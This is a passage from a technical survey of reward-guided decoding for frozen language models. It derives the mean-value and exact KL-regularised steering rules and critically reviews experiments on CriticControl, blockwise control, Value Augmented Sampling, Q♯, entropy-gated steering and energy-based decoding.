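where $\bar V(s)$ is the plain average over the k candidates. In the case above, nothing changes, as it should. When they removed this term in a summarisation experiment, the results became considerably worse. The average gives the twentieth candidate as much weight as the first, however improbable it is. Weighting by the base model's probabilities would come closer to the true value of the text so far, though Han and colleagues do not test that version.

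Dividing by V(s) serves the same purpose for Kim and colleagues. They reweight only the ten most likely tokens. Leaving the others unchanged is consistent with this, because it amounts to giving them a ratio of 1, the ratio for a token that is as good as the average. If the method reweighted the whole vocabulary, V(s) would cancel out. V(s) usually needs no extra computation, since the critic already scored the same text one step earlier, when its last token was still a candidate. After reweighting, they can apply the usual sampling methods, including nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens.

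### Setting the strength

β has no natural size, because it multiplies the reward and so depends on the reward's units. Zhou and colleagues use β = 10 for a reward of 0 or 1. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* uses β = 1, but the reward model that judged its texts gave average scores ranging from about −21 to 16. A difference of 3 points at β = 1 has the same effect as a difference of 0.3 at β = 10, a factor of 20 between two tokens.

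The practical method is to generate texts at several strengths and plot the average reward against the KL divergence, as Mudgal and colleagues do. Over 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.05 per token adds up to 10, the most they consider acceptable. A strength that suits one-sentence summaries may therefore be too high for essays.

Han and colleagues choose the β with the highest reward when they compare their method with others. This risks over-optimisation, although they then use GPT-4 rather than the reward model to judge the texts. They also present β as a setting that users can adjust. With a reward for short answers, the average number of words fell steadily as β rose. With a reward for formality, an explanation of data compression went from jokes at low β to technical prose at high β.

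### The best policy for a whole text

The derivation for one token also works for a whole text, with the finished text y in place of the token and its reward R(y) in place of the value. The policy that maximises β times the expected reward minus the KL divergence over whole texts is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\beta R} \mid x\right].$$

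A program that writes one token at a time needs the corresponding probability of the next token. Adding up π* over all the texts that begin with s followed by a, and dividing by the total for all those that begin with s, gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta R} \mid s \oplus a]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta R} \mid s]}.$$

So the weight on a token is the expected value of $e^{\beta R}$, the average used to compute the corrected value introduced earlier. Mudgal and Han's rule, called the mean-value rule here, uses $e^{\beta V}$, the exponential of the expected reward. The two weights agree at the last token, when the reward is certain, but can differ earlier in the text.

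The exact rule is also a ratio rule, with $e^{\beta R}$ as the quantity to predict. Rohatgi and colleagues treat both rules as cases of one problem, which is to sample finished texts with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,\tau(y)$, where $\tau$ is any non-negative function of the text. Multiplying each token's probability by the expected $\tau$ after that token does this exactly. Setting $\tau$ to $R$ gives Kim and colleagues' rule, and setting it to $e^{\beta R}$ gives the KL-regularised solution. Kim and colleagues' rule therefore also solves a whole-text objective, with reward $\ln R$ and $\beta = 1$.

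In the two-token example, with β at 5 for the two exponential rules and each rule applied at both steps, the results are:

| Rule | Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence | 5 × reward − KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.462 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Ratio of values | 0.45 | 0.696 | 0.239 | 3.24 |
| Mean-value rule | 0.70 | 0.880 | 0.949 | 3.45 |
| Exact rule | 0.41 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 3.63 |

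The mean-value rule makes A the more likely first token, whereas the exact rule makes B more likely. Both rules choose the second token in the same way, so their results differ only because of the first. The mean-value rule has a lower reward and a higher divergence. Its shortfall of 0.176 in the last column equals its KL divergence from the exact policy, an identity that Rohatgi and colleagues prove in general.

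The ratio rule scores lower in the last column because its strength is fixed at a value below β = 5. Its reward is still good for its divergence. The exact rule at β = 2 gives almost the same result, with a reward of 0.698 and a divergence of 0.237.

The order reverses on the objective that Mudgal and colleagues state. That objective is β times the advantage minus the divergence, measured only at the first token, with the base model writing the ending. The mean-value rule scores 0.34 on it and the exact rule scores 0.16. Each rule is optimal for its own objective, but the whole-text objective is usually the relevant one because the program will steer the later tokens too.

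An approximation shows what the mean-value rule leaves out. For small β,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx V + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The exact rule gives each candidate token a bonus for uncertainty in the final reward, because later steering can favor the continuations with higher reward. The variance of the reward is 0.04 after A and 0.10 after B, so B gets the larger bonus. The mean-value rule is nearly right when steering is weak, or when two candidates leave the final reward equally uncertain and their bonuses cancel. It is inaccurate when steering is strong and the reward is much more uncertain after one candidate than after the other.

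Zhou and colleagues also use their two-branch example to show that mean-value steering can drift further from the base model. They compare the divergence from always taking the safe branch, as the mean-value rule does under a strong push, with that from always taking the risky one, as the exact rule does. But this comparison omits part of the exact rule's divergence. The exact rule must also pick an ending that the base model picks one time in twenty, which adds ln 20, or about 3.0. With this term included, the mean-value rule drifts further only if the base model is less than a twentieth as likely to take the safe branch as the risky one. This does not affect the loss of reward described earlier.

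### Q♯: learning what the exact rule needs

Zhou and colleagues' Q♯ trains a critic to predict the distribution of final rewards, not just their average. In the general case, the network divides the range of rewards into bins and learns the probability of each bin. To score a candidate token, the program averages $e^{\beta z}$ over the predicted distribution of rewards z. Only this last step uses β, so the same critic works at every strength. A critic trained by regression on $e^{\beta R}$ would have to be retrained for each β.

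When the reward is 0 or 1, the distribution reduces to a single number, the probability p of success, which is also the ordinary value. The two multipliers are then

$$\underbrace{e^{\beta p}}_{\text{mean-value rule}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}_{\text{exact rule}}.$$

A developer who already has a critic for a 0-or-1 reward can therefore switch to the exact rule by changing one line of code.

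At β = 10, the exact rule favours a candidate with a 90% chance of success over one with a 50% chance by a factor of 1.8, while the mean-value rule favours it by a factor of 55. For candidates with a 2% and a 1% chance, the factors are 2.0 and 1.1. The mean-value rule therefore favours the better candidate too strongly when success is likely and too weakly when it is rare. The two multipliers are equal when p is 0 or 1, which probably explains why both kinds of critic solved Zhou and colleagues' route-finding puzzle, where the first step determines whether the route is right.

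The difference also affects how far the policy can diverge from the base model. As β grows, the exact policy approaches the base model's own successful answers in their original proportions, and its divergence never exceeds ln(1/p), which is 0.36 for a problem the base model solves 70% of the time. Under the mean-value rule with a very strong push, the policy always selects the highest-valued token, however improbable it is, and the divergence keeps growing with the length of the answer.

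The steered policy begins each training text, and the frozen model takes over at a random position and finishes it. Every prefix from that position onwards becomes a training example labeled with the final reward, and each round adds its data to the data from earlier rounds. Zhou and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure converges to the best policy if the network can represent the true reward distribution. That version also chooses one token at random when the frozen model takes over, a step the practical version omits. For 0-or-1 rewards, their bound on the error depends on how rarely the base model succeeds and does not depend exponentially on β.

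They tested Q♯ on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The base models had 8 billion parameters and the critic 1 billion. The accuracies are percentages for a single sampled answer:

| Test and base model | Unsteered | Mean-value rule | Q♯ | KL, mean-value rule | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
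| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is more accurate in all four rows, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. The MATH test has 500 problems, so the standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points, though testing both methods on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Q♯ also reduces divergence by at least half in every row, a much larger difference than in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues varied β on GSM8K, Q♯ was also more accurate at a given divergence, so the gap is not due to a poorly chosen β.

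The formula may not account for all of the gain. Zhou and colleagues describe the earlier methods as using squared error and a fixed dataset. In their ablations on validation problems, replacing squared error with the distributional loss raised accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. A second round of data added 1.2 and 1.1 points, and training on every prefix after the switch, instead of only the first, added 1.8 and 2.9. These gains are as large as the differences between the two methods in the table.

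The results also fall well short of the exact solution. With β = 10, the unsteered Llama 3 model scores 10 × 0.691 = 6.91 on the objective for GSM8K, while Q♯ scores 10 × 0.784 − 2.65 = 5.19 and the mean-value rule scores 1.39. The exact solution could not score below the base model, because leaving the model unchanged is always an option. One likely cause is errors in the critic. Another is that all the answers were sampled at temperature 0.8 with nucleus sampling, which may add to the measured divergence. Someone who cared only about accuracy would still choose Q♯, but the policy in the table is worse than the one its theoretical guarantee describes.

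The same small critic also helped much larger models. On MATH, it raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter critic raised it to 64.1%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gained only about one point, and its accuracy with a majority vote over eight answers fell slightly, from 55.6% to 55.5% and 55.3% with the two critics.

### Choosing between blocks of text

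Instead of changing the probability of each token, the program can let the base model write several short continuations and keep the best one. Mudgal and colleagues call this blockwise control:

1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the frozen model.
2. Score the text so far plus each continuation with the critic.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the chosen continuation contains the end token.

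If M is the length of the whole reply, this is best-of-K with the critic scoring the replies. With shorter blocks, the user can read the first one as soon as the program has chosen it, without waiting for K complete replies. The computation is about the same as for best-of-K with the same K.

Blockwise selection uses only the order of the critic's scores, so the scale and zero of the reward make no difference, and neither does β. K and M set the strength. Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence for a reply of L tokens by

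$$\left(\ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil.$$

With K = 4 and blocks of 32 tokens, a 128-token reply has a divergence of at most 4 × 0.636, or about 2.5.

Longer blocks give more reward for the same divergence. In the two-token example, choosing the better of two complete texts gives a reward of 0.630 at a divergence of 0.13. Choosing the better of two candidates at each token gives 0.647 at 0.20, which is only 0.017 more reward for about 50% more divergence. Mudgal and colleagues found the same pattern when they rewarded helpful and harmless replies, with smaller blocks generally doing worse. They did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens because these would lose the saving over best-of-K.

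Longer blocks can work better partly because short blocks rely more on the base model's average behaviour. With one-token blocks and a very large K, the program would always choose A, whose best ending is worth 0.9, whereas best-of-K would eventually find the text worth 1.0. Two blocks of 32 tokens also differ much more than two candidate tokens do, so a noisy critic is more likely to rank them correctly. Blockwise selection does not solve the KL-regularised objective exactly, but Mudgal and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that best-of-K comes close.

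Zhou and colleagues report similar evidence. When the Q♯ critic picked the best of eight complete answers from the unsteered model, accuracy was 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1, compared with 78.4% and 46.7% when the same critic steered the model token by token. However, picking from eight answers took eight times as much generation, and a plain majority vote over eight answers did about as well on GSM8K (85.8%) and better on MATH (57.0%).

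### Steering only where the model is unsure

At many positions the next token is nearly certain, so scoring twenty alternatives wastes computation. After "in spite", for example, the next word is almost certainly "of". *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, from February 2026, adds a gate that determines at each position whether to use the critic. If the gate is open, the program applies the mean-value rule to the top candidates. Otherwise it samples from the base model.

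The gate that worked best measures the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution,

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_0(a \mid s),$$

and opens when H exceeds a threshold. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the model spreads probability over more tokens. The experiments compared this gate with three others. One opened at random, one opened only for the first tokens of a reply, and one depended on how far back in the text the model's attention reached. On two small models and two sets of 100 prompts, one about safety and one about helpfulness, the entropy gate gave the highest rewards at almost every proportion of steered tokens. Steering only the opening tokens was competitive on the safety prompts when the proportion was low, which makes sense if a refusal depends mostly on its first few words. It did worse on helpfulness.

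In the main experiments, the best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% was often enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Raising β made two of the Qwen3 models less helpful when every token was steered, but with the gate, a larger β gave better results. An error in the critic can change the text at any steered token, so skipping positions where the critic has little to add may remove more noise than guidance.

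The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 across models and tasks. With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69, so a gate at 1.0 would leave a "yes" or "no" to the base model, even when much depends on the answer. It would also leave every token in the two-token example unsteered. The paper's listed limitations include low-entropy tokens with large consequences.

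The critic in these experiments learned from responses in existing datasets rather than the base model's own rollouts, and its loss requires only that its predictions over a response average to the final reward, so it does not estimate the base model's value in the usual sense. In the two-token example, predictions of 0.2 after A and 0.6 after B can give zero loss if the predictions for the finished texts compensate. The true values are 0.70 and 0.36, so such a critic could rank the two tokens in the wrong order. In practice, the loss worked better than ordinary regression on the same data, raising the average score of a steered Qwen3 model from 12.99 to 16.25 on the safety prompts and from 3.13 to 5.53 on helpfulness. The evidence for the gate therefore applies to this particular critic, and a more accurate one might be useful at more positions.

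### Adding critics

With the exponential rule, combining rewards means adding their values in the exponent:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta_1 V_1(s \oplus a) + \beta_2 V_2(s \oplus a)}.$$

Suppose one candidate token has values of 0.6 for quality and 0.3 for brevity, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. With β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 0, the weighting favors the first by a factor of 1.65. Raising β₂ to 2 favors the second by a factor of 1.11 instead. The user can make this change partway through a reply. Each β depends on the units of its own reward, so setting them equal does not make the rewards equally important.

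Blocks are chosen the same way, with the weighted sum as the score. Mudgal and colleagues found that selecting blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness alone also made replies longer. A length penalty returned replies to their original length, but the steered model then beat the base model less often on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The natural way to combine attributes under the ratio rule is to multiply their ratios, but this is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. In the earlier example, where texts are accurate or brief but never both, each attribute has a value of 0.5 and the product is 0.25, although the chance of getting both is zero. As with the exact rule, avoiding this error requires training a critic on each combination of attributes.

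## What the experiments on frozen models found

Kim et al., Mudgal et al. and Han et al. published their experiments in 2023 and 2024, using models that are now old: GPT-2, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. In all three studies, steering raised the text's reward score. The evidence is more mixed on whether readers noticed the change and whether steering did better than best-of-K or PPO.

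### Steering GPT-2's topic, sentiment and tone

In their topic experiment, Kim and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 20 neutral openings once for each of seven topics, so each method produced 140 texts of 80 tokens. Human raters judged whether each text was relevant to its topic.

| Method | Share judged on topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.16 | 14.06 |
| FUDGE | 0.78 | 69.08 |
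| CriticControl | 0.89 | 17.19 |
| CriticControl, topics not used in training | 0.73 | 17.55 |

With 140 texts per method, the lead over FUDGE is about two and a half standard errors. A bigger concern than chance is that Kim and colleagues copied the first two rows, including the human judgements, from the 2021 FUDGE paper, so the two sets of raters may have had different ideas of what counts as relevant.

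The methods also differed in decoding, since CriticControl always chose the most likely next token (greedy decoding) for its topic texts and the copied methods did not. Greedy decoding lowers perplexity with or without a critic, so the large gap in the last column is weak evidence of the critic's effect. A fair test would decode FUDGE and the unsteered model greedily too.

CriticControl did better when the frozen model was larger. The share of on-topic texts rose from 0.85 with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.94 with the largest.

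The sentiment experiment is a cleaner comparison because Kim and colleagues generated all the texts themselves. Each method began with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and continued the openings of 2,500 test reviews. A classifier labelled 57% of the unsteered texts positive. GeDi, which steers using language models trained on positive and negative reviews, raised this to 84%. CriticControl reached 90%, PPO 94%, and the two together 99%. The combination scored 0.80 on an automatic grammar test, below PPO at 0.84 and CriticControl at 0.87.

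The classifier that produced these percentages was also the reward model. CriticControl and PPO both trained on its scores and GeDi did not, so CriticControl had an advantage over GeDi but not over PPO. The comparison with PPO is therefore more informative, and CriticControl's four-point lead there is well beyond chance with 2,500 texts per method.

In the toxicity experiment, Kim and colleagues steered a larger GPT-2 on 10,000 harmless prompts and scored the output with Perspective, a public toxicity classifier that was not used to train the critic. The reported probability of toxic text was 0.081 for CriticControl, 0.128 for DExperts, and 0.520 for the unsteered model. DExperts compares two language models with opposite tendencies at each token. The figures for methods other than CriticControl again come from an earlier paper.

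The critic seems to have learned to anticipate later text, judging by the words it promoted. It lowered the probability of insults, as any toxicity filter would, but it also raised the probability of "application", "Apps" and the word-piece "sci". Kim and colleagues suggest that text about factual matters gives less occasion for aggression. If so, the steering makes the text less toxic partly by changing the subject, which a user may not want.

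### What human raters noticed

Kim and colleagues also showed raters pairs of texts that continued the same prompt. Three people judged each pair, and the sentiment and toxicity tests used 200 pairs per comparison. The same people judged both methods, so these results avoid one weakness of the copied figures.

| Question and rival | CriticControl preferred | Equal | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
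| More on topic, unsteered GPT-2 | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| More on topic, FUDGE | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| More positive, unsteered GPT-2 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| More positive, GeDi | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Less toxic, unsteered GPT-2 | 45% | 17% | 37% |
| Less toxic, DExperts | 50% | 14% | 35% |

The topic result holds up, but the sentiment result mostly does not. If 90% of the steered texts and 57% of the unsteered ones were really positive, raters would have preferred the steered texts by 33 percentage points, assuming they chose the positive text when only one was positive and split the remaining pairs evenly. They preferred the steered texts by 5 points, with a standard error of about 6.

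Kim and colleagues attribute the tie with GeDi to the difficulty of ranking two positive texts. That cannot explain the result for unsteered GPT-2, because the classifier labeled 43% of its texts negative. It seems more likely that the critic learned to favor texts that the classifier labeled positive but readers did not see as positive, though the raters may also have been careless.

The toxicity figures have a similar gap. If 0.520 and 0.081 were probabilities for single texts, they would imply a preference of about 44 points, but the raters' preference was 8 points. Different counting methods may partly explain this. Kim and colleagues evaluated one sentence for each of 10,000 prompts. If the copied figures count every prompt that produced at least one toxic text in several attempts, they will be much higher than the rate for single texts. With 25 attempts, for example, a rate of 3% per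 text would give 53% per prompt.

The ratings support the claim that CriticControl keeps text fluent. Raters found its texts more fluent than FUDGE's by 46% to 34%, GeDi's by 42% to 32%, and DExperts' by 48% to 30%. The results were close against the unsteered models, with CriticControl ahead by 36% to 29% for topic and 39% to 37% for toxicity, but behind by 38% to 44% for sentiment.

### How steering compares with best-of-K

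Best-of-K needs no critic, so a critic is worth training only if it saves computation or time. The clearest saving comes from an experiment in which Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long replies. Blockwise steering with six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50, while generating roughly an eighth as many tokens.

The divergence formula shows how choosing among six candidates per block can match choosing among fifty complete replies. Each choice among six adds at most 0.96 to the divergence, so three blocks add at most 2.9, the same limit as for a single choice among fifty. Repeated small selections can therefore shift the model's outputs as far as one large selection, provided that the critic can tell which blocks are promising.

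Length is an easy reward for a critic to learn because the score is exact and the critic mainly has to recognise when a reply is about to end. Mudgal and colleagues chose length for its exact score, to have a test free of noise and over-optimisation.

When the reward was for helpful and harmless replies instead, a larger PaLM 2 model judged how often each method's replies beat the base model's. Token-by-token steering barely improved on the other methods. Blockwise steering helped substantially but did not match best-of-K, and the same was true for summary quality. One likely reason is that best-of-K ranks replies with the reward model itself, while blockwise steering relies on a critic that was noticeably worse at picking the reply people preferred.

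Han and colleagues got a better result from token-by-token steering. They trained LLaMA to summarise articles with three rewards: whether the article supports the summary (attribution), whether the summary covers the main ideas, and whether it is concise. They used a 780-million-parameter reward model trained on human ratings of each quality. GPT-4 then compared summaries from their method, Value Augmented Sampling, with those from rival methods. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the steered summary.

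| Rival | Average | Conciseness | Main ideas | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 75.0% | 74.9% | 77.0% | 73.1% |
| PPO | 60.1% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.8% |
| FUDGE | 59.7% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 59.2% |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0% | 54.0% | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| Best-of-128 | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 49.7% |

The 49.1% result is close to a tie with best-of-128, and Han and colleagues estimate that their method used at most a sixth of the computation. This is the strongest result for token-level steering in the three studies, but it depends on an unusual judging prompt. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to choose the summary that an invented reader named Diana would prefer, and described her as a lover of literature and a "grammar freak". With these instructions, GPT-4 may give more weight to style than to whether the article supports the summary.

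Han and colleagues also found their steered model comparable to best-of-128 on chat, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Mudgal and colleagues trained their reward model on the same dataset but got little from steering one token at a time. The results disagree even though the two studies are nearly replications of each other.

Several differences could explain it. Han and colleagues used a critic with 7 billion parameters, trained it on prompts from the dialogues themselves, and mixed final rewards with the critic's own predictions in its targets. Mudgal and colleagues used a very small critic and took their prompts from Reddit conversations. Neither study varied these choices in a way that would show which of them, if any, is responsible.

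An ablation by Han and colleagues suggests that the critic's errors on unlikely tokens affect the results. At a fixed β of 5, scoring the top 10 or 20 tokens gave better results than scoring the top 100 or 200. Scoring more tokens brings the method closer to its formula, so it should not have worsened the results if the critic were accurate. Han and colleagues suspect that a short list keeps the steered model closer to the original. The critic may also be less reliable on tokens it rarely saw in training.

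### Whether the PPO baselines were good enough

PPO beat CriticControl on sentiment but did worse than steering in the other two studies. These results could be due to how thoroughly the researchers tuned PPO just as easily as to any advantage of freezing the language model.

Mudgal and colleagues appear to have made a reasonable effort with the trained models. They trained PPO, DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO with different regularisation) several times each, varying the learning rate and the strength of the divergence penalty, but they do not give the number of runs. They also gave DPO and IPO fresh samples from the current policy, which strengthens both methods. They measured divergence over whole texts, which favours the trained models because their objectives use the same measure.

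In the length experiment, token-by-token steering gave more reward for a given divergence than PPO, DPO and IPO. This does not show that a moving critic held PPO back, because DPO and IPO have no critic and also fell behind. Best-of-K beat PPO too, as it had in earlier studies by other groups. A problem shared by all the trained models, such as imperfect optimisation or the choice of penalty, would fit these results better than one specific to actor-critic training.

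Han and colleagues' summarisation results suggest that the PPO runs were weak. GPT-4 preferred the steered summaries to PPO's 60.1% of the time and to FUDGE's 59.7% of the time. PPO did no better against steering than FUDGE, even though PPO had trained on the same reward as the steering critic and FUDGE had learned from human labels without maximising that reward. Best-of-128 selected summaries by the same reward and tied with steering, so the reward was a usable guide, and PPO should have gained more from it than FUDGE did.

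Conciseness is an exception. PPO reached a higher reward than steering, but GPT-4 still preferred the steered summaries. Han and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation by PPO. Their selection rule may have contributed, because they kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward, and an earlier checkpoint with a lower reward might have written better summaries. They also chose the steering strength by reward, but steering did not push the reward as high.

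For summaries, the PPO search covered three penalty strengths at one learning rate, while the critic search covered three learning rates and a range of β values, which take much less compute to test because they need no retraining. On chat, the PPO runs stayed unstable, and the paper notes that other researchers had reported similar trouble with the dataset. PPO is hard to use on this data at that scale, but the failure does not establish a limit on what it can achieve. Anthropic released the dataset with a paper on training an assistant by reinforcement learning, so the method can handle the task.

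DPO is the better baseline on chat because its training worked. Han and colleagues tried three learning rates for DPO and kept the model that most often beat the original model. GPT-4 preferred the steered replies to DPO's 55% of the time. This result is averaged over three random seeds, but they did not report repeated runs for the summaries.

In most of these comparisons, steering also uses more computation to generate text, about 21 times as much as PPO for the summaries. Han and colleagues addressed this by adding a tree search to the PPO model, so that it explored several continuations before choosing a token and used as many arithmetic operations as steering. The preference for steering fell only from 60.1% to 57.0%. But the search used the same weak PPO model, so the comparison did not test how well a good one would do with the extra computation.

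Mudgal and colleagues ran a similar test with a fixed number of parallel candidates. On the length task, blockwise steering of the original model beat best-of-K from a DPO model with 4, 8 and 16 candidates, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. They conclude that blockwise steering is strictly better than DPO even at equal throughput. But on helpfulness and harmlessness, with a DPO model and four candidates, blockwise steering did only as well as choosing among complete replies, though it lets the user start reading sooner.

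Combining trained weights with steering looked more useful than choosing between them. At a divergence of about 5, a DPO model with eight candidates per block did as well as the original model with 32, which cut the extra generation to a quarter. This worked even though the critic had not been trained on text from the DPO model. About half of the DPO model's divergence came from DPO and half from steering.

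The three studies offer little evidence of stability. Kim and colleagues call their training stable, but they publish no training curves or repeated runs and give no details of how they tuned PPO. Han and colleagues mainly document how often PPO went wrong. A direct test would give both methods the same tuning budget, rerun each method's best settings with many seeds, and count how many runs ended with a usable model.

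### Reusing a critic

A critic that works for only one model and one narrow task would have limited use, even if training it took little compute. Kim and colleagues tested their critic on topics that had not appeared in training, including food, cars and music, and raters judged 73% of the texts to be on topic. The figure for unsteered GPT-2 was 16%, but it was measured on different topics, and FUDGE was not included in the test on new topics.

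Mudgal and colleagues used their critics, without retraining them, to steer larger PaLM 2 models. They report that blockwise steering then did as well as best-of-K, both for length and for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is surprising because the critics had learned how the small model would finish a text, and a larger model may finish it differently. Also, steering the small model in the same way had not matched best-of-K on helpfulness and harmlessness.

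Much of a critic's score may reflect the quality of the text already written, which depends less on which model writes the rest. That would help the critic more in choosing between blocks of text, where it has more to judge, than between single tokens. Mudgal and colleagues' transfer results do not show that token-by-token steering still works when the model changes.

Han and colleagues tested their chat critic on MT-Bench, a set of conversations on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The unsteered model scored 3.38 out of 10, the DPO model 3.91, and the steered model 4.29. The critic therefore helped on dialogues from outside its training set, though with the same language model. They also added together the critics for the three summary qualities and compared the result with Rewarded Soup, which averages the weights of three separate PPO models. Steering with the combined critics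 gave higher rewards overall.

Han and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 is the most practical. Without an example in the prompt, the model wrote a working series of calls to the property-search program for 17.4% of queries, and steering it with the critic raised this to 27.9%. With one worked example in the prompt, the model succeeded on 62.8% of queries without steering and 84.5% with it. The example took almost no effort to add and raised the success rate by 45.4 percentage points, about twice the 21.7 points that the critic then added. Without the example, the critic added only 10.5 points. Han and colleagues did not compare steering with fine-tuning the model or with sampling several answers and checking which ones worked.

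### Reward-guided decoding on newer models

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) both cite Mudgal and colleagues and Han and colleagues. The first paper describes token-level steering as a general rule that adds a weighted score for the text so far to each token's log-probability. Under this rule, methods differ mainly in where the score comes from. The paper also introduces a way to balance a reward against a safety cost without tuning the balance by hand.

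Some methods take the score from an ordinary reward model instead of a critic. This avoids training a critic, but the reward model must then score unfinished text. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) warns that such decoding depends heavily on the reward model's fine-grained accuracy.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, avoid unfinished text altogether. Their method, energy-based decoding, repeatedly rewrites the end of a complete reply:

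1. Sample four replies from the frozen model and start with the one that has the highest reward.
2. Divide the current reply into 12 blocks and pick one of the boundaries at random.
3. Keep the text before the boundary and let the frozen model write a new ending.
4. Score the new reply. Keep it if its reward is higher, and otherwise keep it with a probability that shrinks as the loss of reward grows.
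5. Return to step 2, for 12 rounds in all.

The program measures rewards in standard deviations of the first four scores. With β = 3.5, it accepts a reply that is one standard deviation worse with probability $e^{-3.5}$, or about 3%. Accepting some worse replies keeps it from simply climbing towards the highest reward. If it runs for long enough, such a procedure should draw replies from the whole-text optimum, the same policy that the exact steering rule is meant to produce. It doesn't use a critic, so it avoids the errors a critic would introduce.

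The guarantee does not quite hold for the procedure as Wang and colleagues describe it. Their proof requires that the choice of boundary not depend on the current reply, but the boundaries move when the reply's length changes. For example, a 120-token reply has a boundary after token 10, while a 132-token reply has its first boundary after token 11. If a rewrite from token 10 turns the first reply into the second, no rewrite from the same point can turn it back. Twelve rounds are also too few to rely on a long-run result.

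They tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had received no instruction training. Their main rival was power sampling, a slow search that favours replies the model itself finds probable and uses no reward. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Energy-based decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (mathematics) | 0.690 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
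| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.343 | 0.409 | 0.414 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.598 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| WritingBench (open-ended writing) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

On the first three tests, the reward added little to power sampling alone. It made a much larger difference on open-ended tasks, where an answer can be probable and still not do what the user asked. Models without instruction training often continue a question instead of answering it, so they have a lot of room to improve. Part of the gain on mathematics came from better formatting. With Llama 3, the share of replies with an answer in the required box rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, while the share of correct answers rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%.

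The paper does not compare its method with best-of-K at equal compute. Twelve new endings of about half a reply each, plus the four initial replies, come to roughly ten complete replies, so the natural comparison would be best-of-10 with the same reward model. Wang and colleagues' tuning experiments hint that it might do well. When they varied one setting at a time, they got the highest accuracy by starting from the best of 25 initial replies, which is ordinary best-of-25 followed by some rewriting. That accuracy was 0.814, compared with 0.792 for the best β.

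The paper emphasises that its method was up to 18.9 times faster than power sampling. Compared with ordinary sampling, it took 8 to 22 times as long on the mathematics, science and programming tests and 20 to 35 times as long on the open-ended ones. The method also closed much of the gap between the original models and their instruction-trained versions, and sometimes all of it. But the instruction-trained versions needed only one reply per question, so where one exists, using it takes much less computation than steering the original.

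The size of the gains is uncertain too. Qwen2.5-7B's score on Math500 rises from 0.558 to 0.720 in one table and from 62.8% to 64.8% in another. All the experiments used one random seed. Changing the reward model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters left Qwen2.5-7B's Math500 score almost unchanged but lowered its HumanEval score from 0.622 to 0.500. Wang and colleagues conclude that small reward models are sufficient, but the HumanEval drop could equally mean that the results are noisy or that the settings happened to suit the smaller reward model.

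Two studies covered earlier trained critics for recent models. Q♯ improved Llama 3's school arithmetic by about nine points, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* often matched best-of-8 on Qwen3 models with about a quarter of the computation. These results are better evidence that a learned critic is still useful than the results from energy-based decoding, which does not use one.

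All of these methods depend on the frozen model to propose good text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of sampling-based steering and uses the reward model's gradient to choose a few extra tokens that steer the model toward better text. This may produce text that the frozen model would seldom propose, but it works only with a reward that has a usable gradient.

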